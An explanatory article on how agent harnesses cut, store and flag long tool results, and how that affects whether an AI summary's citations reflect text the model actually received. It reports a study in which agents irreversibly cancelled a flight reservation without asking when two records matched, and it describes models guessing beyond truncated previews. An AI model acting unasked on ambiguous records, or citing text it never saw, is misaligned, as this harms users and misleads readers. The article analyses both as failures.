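# Citing Sources in AI-Written Summaries When Tool Output Has Been Truncated

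## How a summarising model receives its material

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to search the web, open files or look up database records. In systems that summarise news, search results or document collections, this software fetches the material, and the model writes its summary and citations from whatever it receives. The software cuts long material before passing it on, so the model often cites sources it has received only in part. Readers, however, usually take a citation to mean that the writer has read the source.

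### From request to context window

Engineers call the software around the model its *harness*. Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains that the harness sends a request to the model, carries out any actions in the reply, returns the results to the model, and repeats this process until the task ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, describes one round of tool use. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the inputs each one takes. If the model needs a tool, its reply includes a structured request, called a *tool call*, that gives the tool's name and arguments, such as a search tool and a query. The application runs the search, then sends a new request containing the original message, the model's reply and the returned text, called the *tool result*. The loop normally ends when the model answers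 without asking for a tool. Web search and page fetching are separate tools, so a model can find a page without opening it.

Tool results go into the model's *context*, which also holds its instructions, the user's question and its own earlier replies. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context as the input to one run of the model, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the *context window* as the hard limit on that count. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives 1,050,000 for OpenAI's model. Ordinary text has about four characters per token; *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) equates 8,000 characters with roughly 2,000 tokens. The model cannot use a page in its summary if the harness has fetched it but kept it out of the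 context, however large the window.

### An invented example: the flood-defence reports

In this invented example, a council officer asks a model to summarise the council's reports on flood defences. The model calls a search tool, which finds fourteen matching reports. The harness shows the model three of them, each with a title and a short extract. The model asks to open report R7, which is 48,000 characters long. The harness fetches and stores the whole report but shows the model only the first 2,000 characters, which mention a proposed budget of £6 million. The council's decision to approve £3.5 million appears at character 31,500. The model writes that the council's budget is £6 million and cites R7.

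The model made nothing up. R7 exists, the link to it works, and the figure of £6 million is in it.

### Why harnesses cut long results

Some tool results are too large for the context window. Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, built a materials science agent with a tool that returned a molecule's electronic structure as a grid of 2,097,152 numbers. They estimated that pasting the grid into the context would have taken about 20.8 million tokens, roughly twenty times the largest windows mentioned above. When they stored the grid outside the context and gave the model a short pointer to it, the whole task took about 1,234 tokens.

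Long input also costs more money, even when it fits in the context window. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, found that three open-weight models cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much per generated token with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Users who pay a flat price per token do not see this difference, but whoever runs the model does. The loop adds to the cost because every new request includes the earlier tool results.

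The third reason is accuracy, and the evidence on it has shifted. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models on inputs of different lengths. When the range was extended from 128,000 tokens to a million, the overall score fell by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 in its non-reasoning mode lost 60.5%. Newer models retrieve information from long inputs far more reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.3% on a retrieval test with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

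Looking up a passage is easier than tracking something that changes over the course of the input, such as a budget that a council proposes, amends and then approves. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall held fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the ability to track such changes declined. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several frontier models handled long inputs well until the task became harder, and then their scores dropped sharply.

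There is a reasonable case for keeping contexts short. Belcak and colleagues repeatedly condensed the history across a broad set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy. They also point out that a developer can store a long input outside the context and give the model a tool for reading parts of it. This depends on the model fetching the relevant parts.

None of these reasons requires a preview as short as the one in the flood example. R7 is about 12,000 tokens long, so sending the whole report once would cost about 12 cents at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens. If all fourteen reports were that long, they would fill about a sixth of the window and cost $1.68 to send. A developer chose the limit of 2,000 characters, perhaps with much longer outputs in mind, and the harness applies it to every output.

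Real harnesses behave in much the same way. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, examined 720 runs of an agent that searches records of computer activity for the causes of faults. The harness had truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, yet the largest prompt in any run filled only 5.75% of the context window. Anyone who looked only at how full the window was would have wrongly concluded that the model had received everything.

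### Four levels of access to a source

A model can cite a source after very different amounts of contact with it.

The least a model may receive is a title or address. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends a version of this, in which the agent holds file paths, stored queries or web links and loads the text when it needs it. Anthropic notes that names and folders carry some information. A title may be enough to establish that a report exists and roughly what it concerns, but it can't support a sentence about the report's findings.

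A *snippet* is the short extract that a search tool shows for each match before the model opens any page. It is taken from the source, usually without the sentences that qualify it. In the flood example, the model has snippets for three reports and nothing for the other eleven matches, not even a title. A summary that refers to "the council's reports" still includes those eleven.

A *preview* is the part of an oversized tool result that the harness shows while withholding the rest. It is harder to recognise as partial than a snippet because it often starts at the beginning of the document and continues in complete paragraphs. For example, the first 2,000 characters of R7 are about 4% of that report.

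*Full text* means that the whole document has entered the context, which opening a document does not guarantee. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system for collecting evidence on the software that healthcare organisations use. The system's agent reads pages truncated to 20,000 characters. That limit is ten times the one in the flood example, but it would still cut the text off 11,500 characters before the council's decision.

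Some arrangements fall between these levels. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents a table of contents for a long report, with the line number where each section began. Such an agent has more than the title and can go straight to the right section, but it has not yet received any of the report's figures.

### Retrieved and delivered

Text is *retrieved* when a tool has returned it and the harness holds it, whether or not the model is shown it. Text is *delivered* when the harness has placed it in the model's context, where the model can use it. In the flood example, the harness retrieved all 48,000 characters of R7 but delivered only 2,000.

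*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) puts the relation into a formula. Let *y* be the complete output of a tool, |*y*| its length and *B* the most that the harness will display. Then:

- if |*y*| ≤ *B*, view(*y*) = *y*;
- if |*y*| > *B*, view(*y*) = head(*y*) + *n* + tail(*y*).

The harness retrieves the full output, *y*, but delivers view(*y*) to the model. This view consists of the head and tail, which are the beginning and end of the output, and *n*, a notice that gives the output's full size and the path to the saved file. The model must request the text between the head and tail if it needs it.

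Joshi distinguishes a harness that truncates a tool result and loses the rest from one that saves the full result and sends a preview with a file path. The paper proposes as a general rule that tool results should be non-empty, bounded in length and kept, though Joshi's own harness failed the matching item on the paper's checklist.

The way a model receives tool output can affect its accuracy even when it can fetch the missing text. Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions that an agent could answer only by running a geochemistry simulator. They took runs by GPT-5.2, stopped each at its first successful simulation and continued it in two ways. In one, the simulator's report appeared in the context. In the other, the agent received the table of contents and could read any section. Accuracy fell from 71.2% with the report to 61.8% with the table of contents, although the simulation was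 identical and the agent could still access every number. The agents often answered from another file, which they had defined themselves, and miscopied its longer numbers.

An agent can still reach the right answer when text is missing. Sehgal and colleagues ran their agent with and without truncation in a controlled experiment. With truncation, the agent had other ways to find the answer and named the culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. On a larger trace, where the relevant evidence was not available elsewhere, it succeeded in none of five runs with truncation and three of six without. The samples are small, and Sehgal and colleagues do not treat the results as proof that truncation alone caused the failures. Still, the results suggest that summaries are most at risk when a fact appears in only one place, such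 as an approved budget given in one paragraph of one report.

A model can also lose material it has already received. Anthropic describes harnesses that free up space in a long conversation by clearing old tool results or replacing the conversation with a summary. A passage delivered at the third step may be gone by the thirtieth, when the model writes the sentence that cites it. An auditor therefore needs to know what the context held when the model wrote that sentence, as well as what it held earlier.

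Sehgal and colleagues observe that an ordinary log of a run typically holds what the model received, so material lost on the way does not appear in it. They could measure the loss because their own transcripts stored both the full result and the text sent to the model.

### Three questions for any citation

The first question is whether the citation *resolves*, meaning that its source identifier (the address, number or path that names the source) leads to the full text. The second is whether the harness retrieved the relevant passage and delivered it to the model. The third is whether the passage supports the sentence. The answers are independent, as variations on the flood example show.

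| What the model saw, wrote and cited | Resolves? | Retrieved and delivered? | Supports the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the preview; wrote "the council's budget is £6 million"; cited R7 | Yes | The proposal was delivered; the decision was only retrieved | No |
| Saw the preview; guessed "the council approved £3.5 million"; cited R7 | Yes | Retrieved, not delivered | Yes |
| Read all of R7; wrote "the council approved £3.5 million"; cited a temporary file since deleted | No | Yes | Yes |
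| Read all of R7; wrote "the council approved £6 million"; cited R7 | Yes | Yes | No |

When a model guesses at what lies beyond a truncated preview and happens to be right, a reader who follows the link finds the sentence confirmed and has no reason to complain. The guessing still matters to readers as well as engineers, because the same habit will produce a false figure on another day, and readers can't tell the correct guess from the false one by looking at the finished summary.

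Answering the second question also shows what to repair. If a model received both figures and chose the wrong one, it misread its material. In the original flood example, the model never received the approved figure, so an instruction to read more carefully would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their experiments. For each run, they check whether the agent computed the right value, whether it saw that value and whether it answered with it, because each failure needs a different remedy.

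The three questions draw on different evidence. Anyone with the citation and access to the source can test whether the citation resolves. Only the harness's records can show what the harness delivered. Checking support requires comparing the passage with the sentence, and part of that work can be mechanical. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, software checks whether a quotation appears on the page by comparing strings, without using a model. A match shows only that the words are there, which is also true of "£6 million" in R7.

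## How an oversized tool result is cut, stored and described

In the flood example, the harness checked the length of report R7 against a limit, saved the text and passed the model only the first 2,000 characters. Another harness might have given the same model all 48,000. Several makers of agent software have published their rules for handling long tool results, and the rules differ enough to affect how far a reader can rely on a citation to R7.

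### Measuring the result

The harness measures the result's length because the model often can't keep it short by asking for less. TrueFoundry, which makes an agent harness, gives the example of an agent that asks for a single pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) and still gets back a very long description.

Counting tokens exactly requires the model's own tokeniser, so harnesses often estimate. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, uses the model provider's counter if there is one. Otherwise it assumes four characters per token for text and two for JSON, a data format. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* gives four characters per token for all content. By those estimates, a 40,000-character database result in JSON counts as 20,000 tokens in Strands and 10,000 in ToolRegistry. Vectara's *Tool-output offloading* describes a limit in bytes that grows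 with the context window up to a fixed ceiling. Most models with large windows reach that ceiling, so a bigger window often doesn't allow a longer result.

Default limits vary widely. Gumloop's *Why Did My Sandbox Output Get Truncated?* gives a limit of 8,000 characters for most tools, which users can't change. Strands sets a limit of 2,500 tokens, or about 10,000 characters, and ToolRegistry sets one of 64,000 characters. *Context Management for Deep Agents* (Curme and Daugherty, 2026) gives a limit of 20,000 tokens for Deep Agents, a LangChain harness. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, limits a result from an external tool server to 25,000 tokens by default and shows a warning above 10,000. A tool's developer can raise that tool's limit to at most 500,000 characters.

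| System | Default limit | What happens to R7 (48,000 characters, about 12,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Gumloop | 8,000 characters | The model sees the first 2,000 and last 1,000 characters |
| Strands Agents | 2,500 tokens | The model sees the first 1,000 tokens, about 4,000 characters |
| ToolRegistry | 64,000 characters | Under the limit |
| Deep Agents | 20,000 tokens | Under the limit |
| Claude Code | 25,000 tokens | Under the limit, with a size warning |

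Gumloop and Strands would not show the council's decision, which is at character 31,500, but the other three have room for it. A reader who knows only which model wrote the summary can't tell whether that model was shown the decision.

A limit on each result does not cap the total, since fourteen reports the size of R7 could each fit within ToolRegistry's limit. When the context overflows, the default conversation manager in Strands cuts tool results to their first and last 200 characters and keeps no copy of the middle. R7 would shrink to 400 characters, under 1% of the report, perhaps several steps before the model wrote the sentence that cites it.

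### Choosing what to show

Showing the beginning works for a news story, which puts its main facts first, but the commands a coding agent runs tend to print their errors last. Vercel's *Tool Output Design*, a lesson from a course on building coding agents, therefore teaches developers to keep the last 5,000 characters of a command's output. Katz's *Dynamic context discovery* describes a similar approach in the code editor Cursor, which writes long output to a file. The agent checks the end of the file first and reads more if needed.

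Gumloop shows both ends of the result, as ToolRegistry does by default. The rationale for ToolRegistry's default is that the start often holds column headings or context and the end often holds a summary or final result. That is sensible for a table or a log, but in R7 the decision is about two-thirds of the way through, so none of these previews would include it.

Deep Agents shows the first ten lines of any result over its limit. The amount of text depends on the file. Ten lines of a report with fixed line breaks might come to 800 characters, while ten lines of a web page saved with one paragraph per line could come to several thousand.

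A cut at a fixed character can also fall in the middle of a record. Suppose a database returns each flood scheme with its proposed budget followed by its approved one. If the cut falls between the two, the preview shows only the proposed budget for the last scheme, with no sign that another figure followed. ToolRegistry's default method reduces this risk by splitting text at line boundaries when there are at least three lines. For JSON, it removes whole items and adds a count of them, so a program can still parse what remains. In the example on its page, two items remain and the count shows that 198 were removed. If the pruned version and its count won't fit within the limit, ToolRegistry uses an ordinary text cut instead, which may break the format.

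Pruning can also cause a model to miscount. If it answers "how many schemes are there?" by counting the items that remain, it will get two.

Vectara shows none of the text. Its message describes the shape of the result, for instance a list of 500 rows with six fields each, and gives its size and number of lines. Vectara acknowledges that this is less helpful for free-form text, which has no fields to name. For a report, a table of contents like the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment serves the same purpose. A line reading "Decision: from character 31,200" would take only a handful of tokens and show the model where to find the approved budget. Because the message contains none of the text, the model also can't copy the £6 million figure from it. However, every question then requires an extra step, including the many that the first paragraph would have answered.

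### Saving the rest

The harness can provide the missing text later only if it saved the whole result before cutting it. In ToolRegistry, storage is off unless a developer turns it on, so by default the cut text is lost and the only remedy is to run the tool again.

When a harness does save the result, it usually keeps the copy (the *artifact*) only briefly. Vectara removes artifacts when the session ends, and Gumloop keeps them for the current conversation. ToolRegistry deletes them after 24 hours, or sooner if its 64-mebibyte store fills up, which would take about 1,400 reports the size of R7. It deletes the oldest artifacts first, regardless of which customer they belong to, so one busy customer's artifacts can displace another's. Strands can keep artifacts in memory, on disk or in Amazon's cloud storage, and by default deletes them after 20 rounds of the agent's loop. If an agent stored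 R7 in round 3 and began writing in round 30, its context might still contain a notice offering the full report after the report had been deleted.

These lifetimes suit the agent, which mostly needs the artifact within the run, but not a reader who follows a citation a month later. The citation therefore has to include an identifier for the report itself, as the later section on source identifiers explains.

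A review comment on the Clawith project describes how reused call numbers can make an old pointer open the wrong file. Suppose a harness saves the result of the third tool call as "call-3" and starts counting from one again after a restart. The third call of the new run overwrites the old file, so a pointer to "call-3" from earlier in the conversation now opens a different document. For a summary, this is worse than an expired artifact, which at least produces an error. ToolRegistry avoids the problem by naming each artifact with 128 random bits.

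### Writing the notice

If the harness cuts a result without marking the cut, the model has no reason to look for more. Vercel calls this worse than no truncation, since the agent acts on incomplete data as if it were complete. In its lesson, Vercel says every tool with potentially long output should cap that output, state how much it left out, and, where possible, provide a way to fetch the next part.

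A *truncation envelope* puts all this into one structured message. No single product described here uses exactly the following version, but most of its fields appear in one or another of them. For R7 it might look like this:

```json
{
  "artifact_id": "res_7c1e9a40b2d84f6e93a5d0c8174be26f",
  "source_id": "R7",
  "original_size_chars": 48000,
  "range_shown": {"start": 0, "end": 2000},
  "truncated": true,
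  "content_hash": "sha256:4be1...09d7",
  "next_cursor": "k3Vq8",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-06T09:30:00Z",
  "read_more": "Send next_cursor to read_artifact for the next 8,000 characters, or search with search_artifact. Later sections may revise figures in this preview.",
  "preview": "(the first 2,000 characters of R7)"
}
```

- The *artifact identifier* names the stored copy, and the *source identifier* names the report. The model needs the first to read on and the second to write its citation.
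- The *original size* and the *range shown* let the model, or an auditor, work out that the preview is about 4% of the report. Both should use the same unit. A size in bytes beside a range in characters invites mistakes, because a pound sign takes two bytes in the usual encoding.
- The *truncated flag* repeats what the size and range already imply, so that nobody has to do the subtraction. A harness should send it with complete results too, set to false. If the flag appears only on cut results, its absence could mean that the text is whole or that the tool never reports cuts.
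- The *content hash* is a fingerprint of the stored file, shortened here from 64 digits.
- The *cursor* is a token that the model sends back to get the next part, in this case starting at character 2,000.
- The *expiry time* gives the moment when the stored copy disappears. An agent on a long task can read what it needs before then.
- The *instruction for reading more* names the tools to use and what to send them.

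All these fields describe the text that reached the harness. If a page-fetching tool had already cut R7 to 20,000 characters, as the tool in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* does with long pages, the harness would measure 20,000 characters and could mistakenly mark the result complete. Any tool that shortens its own output therefore has to pass on a truncation flag.

The wording of the instruction also matters. The notice in Strands includes the line "Use the preview below if it answers your question" and recommends fetching the full content only as a last resort. This saves tokens when the preview contains the answer. In the flood example it would encourage the mistake, because £6 million looks like a good answer to a question about the budget. Strands itself warns that an agent may miss an answer deep in a large result, which is why the instruction in the envelope above mentions possible later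 revisions. The next section discusses whether models act on such notices.

### Reading further into the report

ToolRegistry's reading tool returns 8,000 characters at a time unless the model asks for a different amount. Starting where the preview of R7 stops, the reads would cover these characters:

1. 2,000 to 10,000
2. 10,000 to 18,000
3. 18,000 to 26,000
4. 26,000 to 34,000

The approved figure, at character 31,500, appears in the fourth further read. By then the model has received 34,000 characters, or 71% of the report. The four passages total about 8,000 tokens, but the harness sends the first passage four times, the second three times and so on, for 20,000 tokens in all. Vercel accepts this kind of overhead. Under the 500-line cap in its lesson, a 2,000-line file takes four reads, which it considers less overhead than leaving one huge result in the context for the rest of the session.

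One keyword search could find the figure. The retrieval tool in Strands returns each matching line with five lines of context around it, and numbers the lines so that the agent can ask for more of the passage. A search for "approved" would work if the report uses that word. If the report reads "members agreed to release £3.5 million", the search finds nothing, and the model might conclude that no decision was made. Searching for "million" would be safer here because it would return both amounts and show that they differ, but it could still miss a condition attached to the money if that condition is six lines below the match.

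Other systems give the agent different ways to read a stored result. Vectara adds a query tool that can pull selected fields out of JSON. Gumloop has the agent write a short Python script that opens the saved file and prints only the relevant part. If the script prints more than 40,000 characters, Gumloop instructs the agent to rewrite it.

An agent can get stuck in a loop if the harness treats the output of reading tools like any other output. *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes what happened when a user asked a tool to read a large file. The text went into a temporary file, and the tool returned only the path. Reading that file produced another temporary file and another path, and the user found that this could go on indefinitely. Vectara prevents such loops by always placing the output of its artifact tools directly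 in the context. Strands truncates an oversized retrieval result again but adds advice on narrowing the search.

### Cursors and lists that change

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. MCP's *Pagination* (2026), from the specification dated 28 July 2026, describes how a server returns a list in pages. Each response contains one page and, if more remains, a cursor that the client software sends back to get the next page. A response without a cursor means the list has ended.

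The client must treat the cursor as an opaque token and not try to interpret it. Even an empty string is a valid cursor, so a client that treats one as the end of the list will stop too soon and present a partial list as complete.

This standard cursor covers lists of tools, prompts, resources (the files and other data a server offers) and templates for resource addresses. It does not cover the text a tool returns when a model calls it, so a server that sends R7 as an ordinary tool result has no standard way to deliver it in parts. The developer of the tool or harness has to build one.

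For long material, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a tool to return a link to a resource, which the client can then fetch. The read request shown in Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) includes the resource's address but no range, so following a link to R7 would return all 48,000 characters for the harness to cut. A server can publish a resource's size and the time of its last change, which would be useful in an envelope, but neither is required. If a resource doesn't exist, the server must return an error rather than an empty result, because an empty result could also mean that the resource exists but has nothing in it. The error lets the model writing a summary distinguish a missing report from one that contains no budget.

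According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle, a short string that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. An artifact identifier works the same way, so the specification's advice on handles also applies to artifact identifiers. They should be opaque, and the server should state how long they last, check the caller's permission on every call, and return a clear error when one has expired.

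A cursor that is opaque to the client can still represent a plain number. The Model Context Protocol's C# sample code uses the number of items to skip, and the sample cursor in the specification encodes "page 3". This works as long as the list doesn't change, so it is unreliable for news feeds.

Suppose a feed shows the newest items first in pages of 50. A model reads the first page and receives the cursor "50". Before it requests the second page, three new items arrive and push the older ones down three places. Skipping 50 items now starts the second page at the old item 48, so the model receives three stories twice and the summary may count them twice. Deletions do more damage. If the publisher withdraws three items from the first page, the old items 51 to 53 move up to places 48 to 50, and the second page starts after them. The model never receives those three stories, and neither page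 shows a gap.

The specification recommends stable cursors but doesn't prescribe a method. A server can build the cursor from the identity of the last item it sent, or page through a frozen copy of the list. A harness that has stored the whole feed as an artifact already has a frozen copy, so offsets into it don't shift, but the copy doesn't include anything the publisher adds later.

### What a content hash proves

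The harness computes a content hash from the bytes of the stored file. ToolRegistry records a hash made with SHA-256, a common method. The software pads the file and divides it into blocks of 64 bytes, about 750 for R7. It then processes the blocks in order, updating a 256-bit running value with each one. The value left after the last block is the hash, usually written as 64 digits and letters. If someone changed £3.5 million to £3.6 million, the running value would differ from that block onwards, and the final hash would look unrelated to the original.

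Anyone with a copy of the file can recalculate its hash. If the result matches the hash in the envelope, the auditor can be confident that the copy contains the same bytes the harness stored. The hashes won't match if the council has published a revised R7 at the same address, or if a reused call number makes an old pointer open the wrong file.

A matching hash is no evidence that the report is true, since a forged report has a hash too. It is also no evidence that the model read any of the report. The hash in R7's envelope covers all 48,000 characters, including the 46,000 that the harness held back. To show what the model received, an auditor also needs the range of characters.

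The hashes can differ even when the cited content has not changed. A website may print today's date at the foot of every page, which changes the hash but not the article. Or the harness may have hashed text extracted from a PDF while the auditor hashed the PDF itself, so it helps to record which version the hash came from.

A recorded hash can reveal a change only if it is checked. When ToolRegistry reads a stored result, it compares the file's size with the recorded size but doesn't recompute the hash for each page. The size comparison catches a file that has lost its ending, but it misses a change from "£6 million" to "£5 million" because the size stays the same. A developer would have to run the full verification to catch that change.

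Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, argue that systems should keep the working material behind an answer in a form that people and agents can address directly and tell apart by version. They treat hashes as one possible implementation rather than a core requirement. That is reasonable for evidence tables and plans that a system maintains itself, because it can assign them version numbers. But a council or newspaper can change a page without issuing a version number, and a hash is then often the simplest way to detect the change. A hash gives little protection against someone who can alter both the stored file and the recorded hash, and signed receipts are meant for that case.

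### Passing pointers between tools

Sometimes the model only needs to pass a large result to another tool, without reading it. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, by Labate and colleagues, handles this with pointers to stored data. They wrap every tool in a "mirrored" version. When the model calls one, the wrapper replaces any pointers in the arguments with the data they refer to, then runs the original tool as usual. If the output is large, the wrapper stores it and gives the model a new pointer, made from the tool's name and a unique identifier. If an output has several named parts, each has its own path, so the model can pass on just one.

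In a molecule task, the first tool returned an oversized grid that a second tool needed to find similar molecules. A conventional agent failed as soon as the grid was returned, while the agent with pointers finished in an average of 34 seconds over 50 runs.

They also tested a document small enough to fit in the context, a safety data sheet from which the agent had to list a product's ingredients. Over 50 runs each, the pointer version used an average of 842 tokens and took 11 seconds, while the conventional version used 6,411 tokens and took 43 seconds. They report no error rates for either version's ingredient lists, and they used only one model, Llama 4 Maverick from 2025.

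The ingredients task is close to summarising, and it makes it harder to say whether a source was delivered. One tool extracted the text of the safety data sheet, a second picked out the ingredients, and the model received only the finished list. If the model cites the sheet, the citation may resolve and support the sentence, even though the harness never delivered any of the sheet's text to the model. The same would happen if a tool took a pointer to R7 and returned "approved: £3.5 million". The figure would be right, but its accuracy would depend on the extracting tool, so an auditor would need to know which tool produced it and from which passage. Labate and colleagues leave it to future work to let the agent read chosen parts of a stored result word for word, which a model would need to do before it could quote the council's decision.

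## Whether models open the part that was left out

A truncation envelope lets a model read the rest of a result, but models don't always do so. In one set of production logs, no agent ever requested the second part of a long result. In recent tests, the newest models did look further when a result specified exactly what was missing, but they did no better than older models when nothing marked the gap. When the full result was stored in a file, several models answered from something else without opening it.

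### Requests for the next part

Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied logs from middleware that connects coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, to seven outside services, including a code host and two project trackers. The middleware trims each tool result to a token budget and lets the agent request the rest with a cursor. Results exceeded 8,000 tokens in 37% of calls that fetched epics (large items of work in a project tracker) and 28% of calls that fetched the changes in a merge request. No agent in the logs used a cursor to request more after a shortened result; each went straight on to its next step.

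Even with a rate of zero, many agents may have had the answer they needed in the first part. The count covers only explicit requests with a cursor, so it would not include an agent that ran a narrower search to find a missing item.

It is also unclear whether agents behave this way elsewhere. Two outside teams ran the same extraction software on their own Claude Code logs and shared summary figures about file searches, but these datasets neither confirm nor contradict the zero rate. Petrova and colleagues explain in their appendix that they observed the zero rate only on their own middleware and have no outside verification of it. Their main text says that the rate does not carry over to the outside datasets, which could be misread to mean that the outside agents did ask for more.

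If agents seldom ask for more, the harness has to get the right material into the first part. Petrova and colleagues treat this as a packing problem. Each item *i* in a result has a value *vᵢ*, a length in tokens *cᵢ* and a marker *zᵢ*, which is 1 if the harness includes the item and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget of *B* tokens, the harness looks for the selection that:

- makes Σ *vᵢzᵢ* as large as possible;
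- keeps Σ *cᵢzᵢ* ≤ *B*.

A quick method that comes close is to rank the items by value per token and add them until the budget runs out.

The hard part is judging how useful each item is. The researchers tested six scoring methods on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The correct answer for each task was the file that programmers changed to fix the bug. The usual order of a file search put that file first in 24.2% of tasks. Scoring each file by the words its path shared with the bug report raised this to 35.0%, but adding four more signals, such as the file's age and its depth in the folders, lowered it to 30.2%.

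Ranking the right file higher did not improve the models' answers. The researchers gave five models the bug report and the list of candidates for 100 tasks in which the search had found the right file. The keyword score raised the share of tasks with the right file in first place from 50% to at least 70%. Accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +2.2 percentage points, with no statistically significant changes. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the right item has to be somewhere in the first part, but its rank there hardly matters.

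The claim about rank needs some caution, because the models were instructed to ignore the order of the list and because file paths are quicker to compare than the sections of a long report. The claim about inclusion is hard to dispute, since the search missed the right file in 221 of the 500 tasks, and reordering the results could not have fixed that.

For the flood example, this suggests choosing the preview of R7 by relevance instead of position. A harness could split the report into sections, score each one against the officer's question and fill the 2,000 characters with the best matches. A passage about the council's budget decision would then have a good chance of replacing the introduction. Nobody has tested this on summaries of reports, and a keyword score would miss a decision that was phrased unexpectedly.

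### Signals that something is missing

An agent may not look further because the result gives it only a weak sign that there is more to find. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the sign and kept the task the same. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations fit the name. The agent has tools to search, open records and irreversibly cancel a reservation. Because both reservations match equally well, it should ask the user which one to cancel, so the researchers measured how often it went ahead without asking.

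They ran 36 earlier agents from many vendors 80 times each in every condition, except that only 35 of the agents were run in the condition with a note. They also ran three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% |
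| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

Most earlier agents stopped when they saw both reservations, but when they saw only a count of two, they acted in more than half of all runs. Most could report the count when the researchers asked separately, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. Of the agents that could report it, most still acted in at least a quarter of their runs.

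The newest models opened the second record every time the search counted it, and then never acted. Opening the record also seems to have kept earlier agents from acting. Those that opened it rarely acted, while about three quarters of the others did. This is only an association, because the agents chose whether to open it. More reasoning also helped. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. It acted in fewer than 5% of runs with two records, and still acted in nearly all runs with one.

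The results also suggest how to word a truncation notice. A note that other records *may* match made the newest models cautious even when only one record existed, because the wording was the same whether or not there were others. A count let them act when there was one record and stop when there were two. For a long document, giving the exact size and the range shown serves the same purpose as a count, while "output may be truncated" is more like the note. The notice also has to be in the result. When only the tool's description mentioned the limit, even the newest models often went ahead.

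A count worked much better on earlier agents when it contradicted something the user had said about the record. In a second set of tasks, a user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record showed one item. The 27 agents that acted reliably when the claim was true still took the requested action in 28% of runs when they saw the count, and in 29% when the search listed the item. By extrapolation, a notice on R7 might also work better if it mentioned a later decision on the budget as well as the 46,000 missing characters. A table of contents with a "Decision" heading would be an easy way to test this.

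The newest models always followed up a counted record, but the agents in the middleware logs never sent a cursor. This may be because the two studies involved different models and different stakes. In the reservation tasks, a single extra call could prevent an irreversible mistake, whereas an agent fixing a bug might reasonably doubt that a second page of issues is worth the tokens. Summarising is probably closer to fixing the bug, because a wrong budget figure doesn't feel as final as a cancelled flight. The newest models may therefore not follow up as consistently when they write summaries.

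### When nothing marks the gap

When nothing indicated that a second record existed, the newest models acted in 93 to 100% of runs, about as often as when there was only one record. Zhao and colleagues prove that no improvement to the model can fix this.

Suppose database A holds one reservation for Sophia Silva and database B holds two, but B's search returns only the first, and nothing else the agent is allowed to read differs between the databases. The agent starts with the same request in both cases, so it chooses its first step with the same probabilities. The tools then return the same text, so the agent has the same context for its second step, and so on until it acts or asks the user a question. Therefore *P*(A) = *P*(B), where *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the agent's chances of acting before it asks when it uses each database.

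In practice, small details such as reservation numbers may differ. The proof covers this case with the inequality |*P*(A) − *P*(B)| ≤ *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance between the transcripts. This distance measures, from 0 to 1, how well anyone could tell from a transcript which database produced it. If *d* is 0.05, the agent's chances of acting can differ by at most five percentage points.

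Telling the agent to be careful doesn't solve the problem when the search hides a record. The researchers added a line to the prompt that limited the agent to actions the user's words authorised. When the search returned a count of two, this line reduced how often earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. When the search hid the second record, the line made most agents more hesitant, but they were about as hesitant with one record as with two.

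The argument applies to a summary if a tool cuts R7 to 2,000 characters, leaves no mark and discards the rest. The model then can't tell the shortened R7 from a complete report of that length, so it can add a warning to every summary but can't limit the warning to incomplete reports. If a reading tool can still retrieve the full text, the model can discover the gap, but only by checking results that look complete. A cut in the middle of a sentence would give it a clue that text is missing.

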